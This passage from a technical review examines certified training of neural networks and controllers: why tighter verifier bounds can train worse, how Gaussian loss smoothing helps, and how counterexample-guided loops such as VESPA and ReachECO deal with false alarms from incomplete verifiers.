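If E distorts the gradient, a tighter verifier should be a better guide. Research on image classifiers has shown that this isn't always true. A verifier certifies a classifier for an image if it proves that no change to the pixels up to a given size alters the classification. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same network on several kinds of bounds, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

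| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with intervals for the inner layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, based on zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tightness score measures how well each method certifies an ordinarily trained network. CROWN is by far the best verifier of such a network, but training on its bounds left almost a third of the images uncertified, more than twice as many as training on interval bounds.

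Good networks still exist under the tighter bounds. hBox, for example, is strictly tighter than interval arithmetic, so on every network it can certify every image that interval arithmetic can. The best network for intervals therefore scores at least as well with hBox. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem. Yet training on hBox gave a worse result, so gradient descent must have failed to find the better networks. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of the loss that could explain this failure, continuity and sensitivity.

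A loss is discontinuous if a tiny change in a weight can make it jump. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give an example with one neuron:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1.

The true minimum of y is 1 for any w up to 1. The neuron's input lies between w − 1 and w + 1. CROWN's usual rule bounds the ReLU from below by a line of slope 0 if w is negative and slope 1 if w is positive. The lower bound on y is therefore exactly 1 for negative w, but drops to 0 just above w = 0 and then rises in proportion to w.

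Suppose we want to prove that y is always at least 0.5, and w is currently 0.1. The bound is 0.1, so the verifier raises a false alarm. The bound's slope is positive, so training increases w and must bring it to 0.5 before the proof succeeds. Reducing w by slightly more than 0.1 would have made the bound exact, but the gradient does not reflect that jump. Interval arithmetic avoids this problem here because its lower bound, ReLU(w − 1) + 1, is exact and continuous.

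A loss is sensitive if its slope changes quickly as the weights change. CROWN substitutes the lines for one layer into those for the next, so a change in one weight can affect the result through many products. The slope at the current weights may then be a poor guide even a short distance away. This makes training more likely to get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step makes the loss worse although much better solutions exist elsewhere. Interval bounds are less sensitive. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to modify the tighter methods to improve one property, but this often made another worse.

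### Smoothing and the recent state of certified training

Loss smoothing is a remedy for both problems. It replaces the loss at w by its average over many randomly changed copies of the weights:

L_σ(w) = average of L(w + σz),

where z is normally distributed noise. Balauca and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average is continuous and differentiable everywhere, even if L has jumps. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.1, smoothing changes the slope of the lower bound at w = 0.1 from 1 to about −1.6. Training now reduces w, towards the nearby solution. At w = 0.2 the slope is still positive, because too few of the random copies fall on the other side of the jump.

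A larger σ lets the average include more distant jumps, but it also blurs the useful features of the loss. For a small image network, Balauca and colleagues found that a σ of 0.000001 was too small to help, 0.00005 removed an unwanted local minimum, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

In one test, smoothing the gradient reversed the ranking of the two methods. With ordinary gradients, training on intervals certified 91.2% of the images and training on CROWN certified 90.0%. With smoothed gradients, intervals certified 90.5% and CROWN 91.9%. The paradox therefore seems to come from the optimisation, as the theorem suggests. However, CROWN with smoothing certified only 0.7 percentage points more than intervals with ordinary gradients, and smoothing takes more computation because it requires evaluating many copies of the network.

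According to the same paper, all the leading training methods for image classifiers in 2024 still used interval bounds, combined with adversarial training. Some deliberately narrowed the intervals so that they no longer contained every possible output. This reduces the error term but makes the bounds unsound. A training loss can underestimate the worst case and still be useful, so this does no harm as long as a sound verifier, which must never underestimate it, checks the finished network.

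Networks trained for certification can still be difficult to verify. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a set of problems called "Challenging Certified Training". On some of these, only one verifier succeeded, in one case after eight minutes, and many others have a question mark instead of a result. The problems were presumably chosen for their difficulty, so they don't show how often such training fails.

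### Whether the paradox applies to controllers

There is much less evidence on controllers. In a small experiment on the oscillator, Wang and colleagues compared two precision settings of ReachNN. Training took about 40 steps of 115 seconds each with tighter bounds, and about 55 steps of 86 seconds each with looser bounds. Each step was therefore more effective with tighter bounds, contrary to the paradox, but the total time was almost the same, at 77 and 79 minutes.

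This test is too limited to settle the question. The network had one hidden layer of two neurons, and the horizon was 15 steps. Wang and colleagues also estimated the slope by comparing two versions of the controller whose weights differed by random amounts, which is less easily distorted by a jump than an exact gradient is. Both settings used the same kind of polynomial bound, whereas the largest differences among image classifiers were between entirely different methods.

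The other controller experiments don't isolate the effect of tighter bounds on training. CAROL trains on intervals and then checks the result with CROWN, which makes sense if the paradox holds. But Yang and colleagues chose intervals because they are quick to compute, and their main results don't include training on CROWN. Chaudhury and colleagues trained successfully on CROWN bounds, as did Shen and Chou on a combination of CROWN and Taylor models, but neither group's main results include a comparison with intervals on the same tasks. Their successes do at least show that tight bounds can be used to train controllers.

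The balance is probably different from that in image classification. A classifier runs once, but a controller in a closed loop runs repeatedly, so the error of a loose method can grow exponentially with the horizon. When training on intervals turns u = −kx into a controller that does nothing, a better optimiser would not help, because doing nothing is the true minimum of that loss. Controllers also tend to be small, so they have fewer neurons at which CROWN's rule can switch between its two slopes.

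On the other hand, the verifier applies the rule again at every step, so over 20 steps there are 20 times as many places where the loss might jump. A jump at an early step also affects all the later sets. Which effect dominates probably depends on the horizon and network size. Training the same controller on both kinds of bounds, over several horizons, would answer the question.

### Verifiability against performance

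A controller trained to be easier to verify may do its task less well. Wendl and colleagues found this with a quadrotor that moves only up and down. Penalising only the actor's set gave the most robust controller, but it climbed to the goal more slowly. When the observation errors were small or absent, it could do worse than a controller from ordinary training. Giving the critic's set some weight in the penalty recovered much of the verified performance at small errors. On the navigation task, training took 1.9 times as long as usual when the penalty applied only to the actor, and 5.3 times as long when the sets also went through the critic.

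Yang and colleagues measured returns with and without an attack that looks for the observation errors that change the action most. The ordinary controllers come from MBPO, the algorithm on which CAROL is based:

| Robot | MBPO | CAROL | MBPO, attacked | CAROL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 | 3,290 | 2,874 | 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 | 5,697 | 406 | 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 5,822 | 2,315 | 3,962 |
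| Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,784 | 3,617 | 3,774 |

Without an attack, only HalfCheetah lost a substantial part of its return, about 24%, and its results varied widely from run to run. On Ant, CAROL did better even without an attack. Returns under attack improved on all four robots. These returns come from actual runs, so the verifier's error doesn't affect them, and they show that training improved the controllers' actual robustness as well as their verified bounds.

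Shen and Chou likewise report only a slight loss of accuracy in normal operation. When they planned a robot's movements with their models and with ordinary ones, success rates were similar under small disturbances. Under large disturbances the ordinary models did much worse, especially on the quadrotor, so part of the benefit was again real.

In these experiments, the penalty usually did little harm and often improved the controller. A controller that overreacts to small changes tends to have both a large true reachable set and a large error, so the gradients of the two point in similar directions. They conflict when the task needs a steep response, as in the cruise control, or when the error depends on something unrelated to safety, like the angle in the rotating system. The published tasks may also favour the method, since researchers rarely report problems on which training didn't help.

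How much performance is worth giving up for faster verification depends on how often the verifier has to run. CORA takes about seven minutes to verify the standard navigation controller. If the controller is verified once before use, saving those minutes hardly justifies a slower vehicle. But Chaudhury and colleagues intend the vehicle to repeat the check while it is moving, because its goal or the obstacles may change. Seven minutes would then be too long, and even two seconds may be.

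## Training experiments that return to the states a proof did not cover

Besides a bound, a failed verification shows which computed sets touched the unsafe region and at which step, so training can return to the states involved. The user verifies the controller, extracts the failing states, trains on them and verifies again, until the verifier finds a proof or the user runs out of time or memory. Unlike training on a verifier's bounds, this loop doesn't need a gradient of the verifier's calculation.

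### How a false alarm affects the loop

In the first step, a false alarm keeps the loop running, so training keeps changing a controller that was already safe. In the second, it adds spurious states to the training set. The harm these states do in the third step depends on how training uses them.

Suppose a car should brake in some state because braking earns 10 points over the rest of the run and swerving earns 6. The verifier wrongly reports that braking leads to a collision. If the training program subtracts 20 points for braking, braking is worth −10 and the agent learns to swerve. If the program instead only starts extra practice runs from this state, the simulated car brakes safely and earns 10 points, so the agent keeps braking and the false alarm wastes only practice time. If half of all runs start from the verifier's states and three quarters of those states are false alarms, about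 38% of the practice is wasted.

Some spurious states are more harmful because the controller does fail from them, even though no run from the initial set reaches them. Simulation from such a state shows a true violation, so the controller is trained to prevent an accident that could not happen in use. A small network or tree may lose some performance elsewhere as a result.

As with training on bounds, a sound final proof protects safety in all these cases, but it doesn't protect performance.

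### VESPA's loop

VESPA, the program by König and colleagues, uses the failing states only to find the earlier states that led to them. Its controllers are decision trees, and the verifier records the sequence of actions that led to each computed set. When a set leaves the safe region, VESPA takes the part outside and applies the inverse of the machine's motion for one recorded action at a time, beginning with the latest. It goes back because the controller cannot learn to keep a pole up from states in which the pole has already fallen. For the pole on a cart, VESPA goes back ten steps, which König and colleagues chose after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14 on separate controllers. For the car in the valley, it goes back all 200 steps, because the car's first actions may cause it to miss the deadline.

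Walking back can also show that a state is spurious if the walk reaches the start of the run and ends outside the initial set, as it would for the rotating system's false alarm at step 3. Walking back ten steps from a violation at step 64 can't provide this check, because the walk stops at step 54.

VESPA then trains the tree for 100,000 simulated steps. Half the runs start from the extracted regions, which are chosen with equal probability regardless of size. The other half start from the usual initial set to preserve the controller's performance on ordinary cases. A run that starts partway through the horizon lasts only for the remaining steps. In the pole task, a run that reaches an unsafe state in the simulator ends with a penalty of 100 points. The verifier's report alone never causes a penalty.

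Finally, VESPA verifies the new tree and keeps it only if the proof is at least as long as before (for the pole) or covers more of the starting positions (for the car). Otherwise it discards the new tree and retrains the old one with different random numbers.

The control experiment used the same loop, including the verifier's decision to keep or discard each tree, but drew every starting state from the usual initial set. Any systematic difference between the two experiments therefore comes from the starting states.

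| | Before | VESPA | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: mean number of proved steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Pole: mean return, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Pole: runs ended by lack of memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Car: runs that ended with a proof | – | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Car: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On the pole, VESPA passed 85 proved steps after two rounds of training, while the control needed ten rounds. After three rounds, VESPA's proof was longer in 26 of the 48 pairs that began with the same tree and random seed, and the control's was longer in five. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 48 pairs come from only 12 distinct controllers.

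Both final averages are lower limits, because König and colleagues ended a run when the verifier ran out of memory and recorded the steps proved so far. More of VESPA's runs ended this way, which suggests that the true difference is larger, but the data do not show how far the proofs would have gone. No tree received a proof for all 200 steps. The experiment left out 13 pretrained controllers on which the verifier had run out of memory at the outset, so the results may not apply to trees that are harder to analyse.

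VESPA's longer proofs came with a lower return. König and colleagues suggest the return fell because training runs stop at step 200 while the return counts 500 steps. The control had the same limit but lost only 19 points, compared with 73 for VESPA, so the limit alone doesn't explain the difference. VESPA's runs from the extracted regions were even shorter, which may explain some of it. Training on situations that seldom or never occur could explain the rest. The median return fell only to 492, so most of the loss came from a minority of trees.

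The evidence for VESPA on the car is weaker than the totals suggest. Both methods found a proof in 42 pairs, only VESPA did in 11, and only the control did in four. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. König and colleagues also ran each tree with and without its redundant branches, which don't affect its actions. VESPA led by 26 proofs to 25 without the branches and by 27 to 21 with them, so almost all of its lead came from the trees that kept them, although both groups began with identical behaviour.

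### Whether the improvement shows that the counterexamples were real

König and colleagues argue that since the counterexamples improved training, spurious ones either do not occur or have too little effect to impair it. But in their own test with smaller boxes, most of the reported violations they checked for the pole turned out to be spurious, so spurious counterexamples do occur. They may have too little effect to impair training, but that doesn't imply they are rare.

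Training from difficult states can help even when the controller already handles them. The pole normally starts within 0.05 of zero in every variable, and a good controller keeps it near there, so ordinary runs contain few examples of recovery from a large tilt. Starting a run near the edge of the safe region provides such an example, whether or not the verifier was right about that state.

The advantage over the control was small and uncertain on the car, where almost all the unproved regions contained a real failure. It was clearer on the pole, where many of the reported violations were spurious. This is also not the pattern we would expect if the benefit came from real failures.

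An important weakness of this comparison is that the control for the car was already training in the unproved regions. All the extracted regions lie in the initial set, and at first about 44% of that set had no proof, so the control drew about 44% of its starts from unproved regions, compared with 72% for VESPA. The difference grows as training succeeds. When only 1% of the set is left without a proof, the control draws 1% of its starts from there, while VESPA still draws half.

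A third group of runs would settle the matter if it drew half its starts from late states that the verifier has already shown to be harmless. If these starts helped as much as VESPA's counterexamples, the benefit would come from practising in unusual states, and the improvement would not be evidence of how many alarms were false.

### Growing horizons and several controllers

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) makes more direct use of the unproved regions by adding them to the training loss. The controllers are neural networks, and α,β-CROWN computes the bounds. Training starts with a controller from an ordinary safe-learning algorithm and follows a curriculum of growing horizons. In phase k, the verifier checks step k for every cell of a grid over the initial set, and training continues on the cells that fail until they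 all pass or a limit is reached. A change that fixes step 20 could break step 12, so the loss also includes cells whose bounds came close to the unsafe set in earlier phases.

For an obstacle between a and b, and computed bounds from l to h, the loss for a cell is

max(h − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0).

If the obstacle lies between 1 and 2 and the bounds are 0.5 and 1.1, the loss is 0.1 · 1.5 = 0.15. If the true set reaches only to 0.95, the controller is safe but receives the same penalty as one with the same bounds that really enters the obstacle. Wu and colleagues limit the weight of this term to a fixed proportion of the ordinary training loss, which also limits the damage from false alarms.

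The verifier probably raised many false alarms at the start. Wu and colleagues tested five existing safe-learning algorithms on a simulated quadrotor task with moving obstacles. For four of them, the verifier could not prove any part of the initial set safe for 50 steps, although sampling ten million starting states revealed violations in less than 1% of the set. With a controller from one of these four algorithms, most of the regions added to the loss would be spurious.

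The curriculum often left a few cells unproved. Wu and colleagues grouped these by the obstacle or limit involved and trained a separate copy of the controller for each group. At run time, the machine looks up its starting state in a table and uses the controller with a proof for that state. A false alarm in one cell may therefore add an unnecessary controller, but it doesn't change the behaviour elsewhere. Using several controllers instead of one raised the proved share of the initial set to 100%, from 97.6% and 96.9% for the two flat quadrotor tasks and 74.7% for the three-dimensional one.

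| Task | Steps proved from every start, best earlier method | Wu and colleagues | Reward, best earlier method | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Avoiding vehicles | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| Flat quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| Flat quadrotor, moving obstacles | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

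The step count exaggerates some of the differences because a single unproved cell ends it. In lane following, one earlier method has a count of only 7, even though the verifier proved 99.8% of its initial set safe for all 80 steps. The horizons are also short in real time. A quadrotor step takes 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. The proofs apply to neural networks that approximate the vehicles' motion, and these networks are small, with at most 16 neurons in each of two layers.

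To save memory, Wu and colleagues calculated the bounds in blocks of steps and started each block from a box. On lane following, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training over 20 steps from 186 seconds to 25. But each new box brings back some of the wrapping effect, which the training has to overcome.

The comparison was out of date by 2026, but parts of the approach had lasted. For example, Shen and Chou's training on reachable sets also starts with short horizons and gradually lengthens them.

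### Counterexample-guided synthesis and repair

These loops are variants of an older idea called counterexample-guided synthesis. A program proposes a candidate, a verifier looks for a counterexample, and the program rules out that candidate and every other one that fails in the same case. A spurious counterexample is particularly damaging here because it can permanently exclude good candidates.

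Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, avoided this problem by using a falsifier instead of a verifier. The falsifier simulates a run, finds the point where the vehicle comes closest to the edge of its permitted corridor, and uses gradients to adjust the starting state so that the vehicle comes closer still. Every counterexample is therefore a concrete run in the simulator. A slower controller, which plans ahead by optimisation, then supplies better actions for the states along each of these runs, and the network learns to imitate them.

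The loop succeeded on 44 of 50 problems with cars and quadrotors, using networks of fewer than three layers with ten neurons each. Success means that the falsifier found no more violations within its budget, which does not prove that none remain. Such a loop has no false alarms but can stop too early, whereas false alarms from an incomplete verifier may keep a loop from ever stopping.

Even with a perfect verifier, a loop that repairs a network after each counterexample may not end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies networks in isolation and assumes that the verifier is complete, so all its counterexamples are real. After each counterexample, the repair step finds the best network that is correct on all the counterexamples so far.

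| Model and requirement | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, linear requirement | Yes, with the worst counterexample each time |
| Single ReLU neuron, linear requirement, box of inputs | Yes, with the worst counterexample each time |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | No |
| Any model, with an arbitrary counterexample each time | No |

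They prove the last row with a model that has one adjustable number θ and computes θ − x. The output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1, and θ should be as close to zero as possible, so the right answer is θ = 1. A verifier that looks for the worst case returns x = 1, and the loop ends after one repair. But a verifier that returns any counterexample might give 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest case, so θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends.

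In practice, stopping at the first counterexample usually took more rounds but less total time than searching for the worst one, both for image classification and for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. On the image network, Boetius and colleagues also tried a falsifier about ten times as fast as the verifier. They called the verifier only when the falsifier found no more counterexamples, which made the repair much faster.

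The loop can get stuck in a simpler way if the verifier is incomplete. The verifier may return a spurious counterexample, an input on which the network is already correct. The repair step then adds a requirement that the network already meets, so it may return the same network, and the verifier raises the same false alarm again. To make progress, the program has to tighten the analysis or change a controller that was already correct.

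### Repairing one cell at a time

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) accept the second option but try to change as little as possible. Their controllers divide the state space into cells with one action each. When a computed set fails, their program, ReachECO, searches for another action that keeps every state in the set safe. If there is none, as when a car is already too fast to stop, it goes back one step and searches for an action that allows a safe continuation from there. The new actions form a patch, and the controller stays the same in all other cells.

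ReachECO always ends if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite and the solver that combines the changes finds a solution whenever one exists. It returns either a proved controller or "unknown". With an exhaustive search, it will find a repair if any choice of actions for these cells would pass the verifier's analysis. A controller that is safe but that the verifier can't prove safe doesn't count as a solution. Kresse and colleagues call the exhaustive search largely aspirational, and their experiments try only a limited list of actions.

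One of Kresse and colleagues' test cases may well be a repaired false alarm. A controller for a simulated car had no unsafe run in 1,000 trials, but verification failed after three steps. ReachECO found a proof in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the sampled runs almost never visited. They say these cells may contain either rare failures or artefacts of the over-approximation; the 1,000 safe runs cannot rule out rare failures.

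If a repair changes the controller little enough, it may not matter whether the alarm was false. Retraining is less selective. In a car-following task where both methods were given the states from which a collision was unavoidable, both ended with a proof of safety, but ReachECO changed about 8% of the controller's actions and a loop of verification and retraining changed about 97%. ReachECO also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, which suggests that the original controllers had real faults. When the methods were given only the states that counted as a collision, ReachECO still proved all five controllers safe for an unlimited time, while a retraining method without a verifier produced none that was safe in every simulated run.

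### Bounding the violation

A training loop that cannot remove every possible violation may still limit how large the violations are. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) train a network to steer a robot of any polygonal shape among obstacles. They divide the robot's possible positions and orientations into cells and, for each cell, use interval arithmetic to bound the region the robot could occupy one step later. If that region overlaps an obstacle by more than a chosen tolerance, they split the cell. They alternate this splitting with training that penalises the remaining overlap.

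Splitting cells first reduces the verifier error that enters the loss. It also saves computation, because cells far from any obstacle can stay large. Some false overlap remains, so the bound may overstate the danger and the penalty may still discourage a safe action.

Cells at the edge of the safe region contain both safe and unsafe positions, and their size limits how far the robot can protrude into an obstacle. Take a robot whose farthest point is r from its centre of rotation, and cells of width ε in each direction. A point on the robot can then be at most

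√2 · ε + 2r · sin(ε/2)

from where it would be in some safe position. With r = 0.5 metres and ε = 0.1 (metres and radians), this is about 0.19 metres. The formula that Vlantis and colleagues print gives 0.29 metres. It appears to lack a square root in the rotation term, but it doubles the other term, so it is still a valid limit for a robot of this size.

The guarantee on the robot's movement covers one step. If no cell overlaps an obstacle after that step, the same argument applies to every later step, so the robot is safe forever. With a positive tolerance, the robot may end the step outside the cells that the analysis covers, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the next step. The program also removes the smallest cells if they still exceed the tolerance, and the guarantee doesn't apply when the robot starts in one of those cells.

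### Sorting failures before training on them

These experiments support falsifying first, then refining, then retraining. None of them tests the whole sequence, but there is some evidence for each part.

Falsification comes first because it takes little compute and any failure it finds is conclusive. For the car in the valley, it settled almost every unproved region. The runs must start in the initial set, because a failure in a run that starts from a late computed set shows only that the starting state is dangerous, not that the system can reach it. A search guided by gradients, like that of Clavière and colleagues, may find failures that random starts miss.

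If the falsifier finds nothing, the next step is to verify the region again in smaller pieces or with a tighter method. This helped on the pole, but it is slower than simulation. Verifying 16 smaller boxes would take 48 minutes if each took the median three minutes. The region remains unresolved if the new proof gets further but still stops before the horizon.

| Result for an unproved region | Use in training |
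|---|---|
| A run from the initial set violates the requirement | Start extra runs there and penalise the violation |
| A finer or tighter analysis proves the region safe for the whole horizon | No special treatment |
| Neither | Start some extra runs there, with a penalty only if a simulated run fails |

Suppose that of 100 unproved regions, 40 contain a real failure and 60 are safe. If the falsifier finds 36 of the failures and refinement proves 45 of the safe regions, 19 regions remain unresolved. Removing the proved regions shrinks the training set from 100 regions to 55 and reduces the share of false alarms from 60% to 27%. Those false alarms have no separate penalty.

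The best division of effort between falsification and refinement changes during training. Early on, most failures are likely to be real, so a falsifier can supply enough of them and refinement would mostly waste time. Refinement becomes more useful as the controller improves and the share of false alarms rises. If refinement takes too long, a small repair like those Kresse and colleagues make can still produce a proof, and comparing the controller's return before and after the repair will show how much return was lost.
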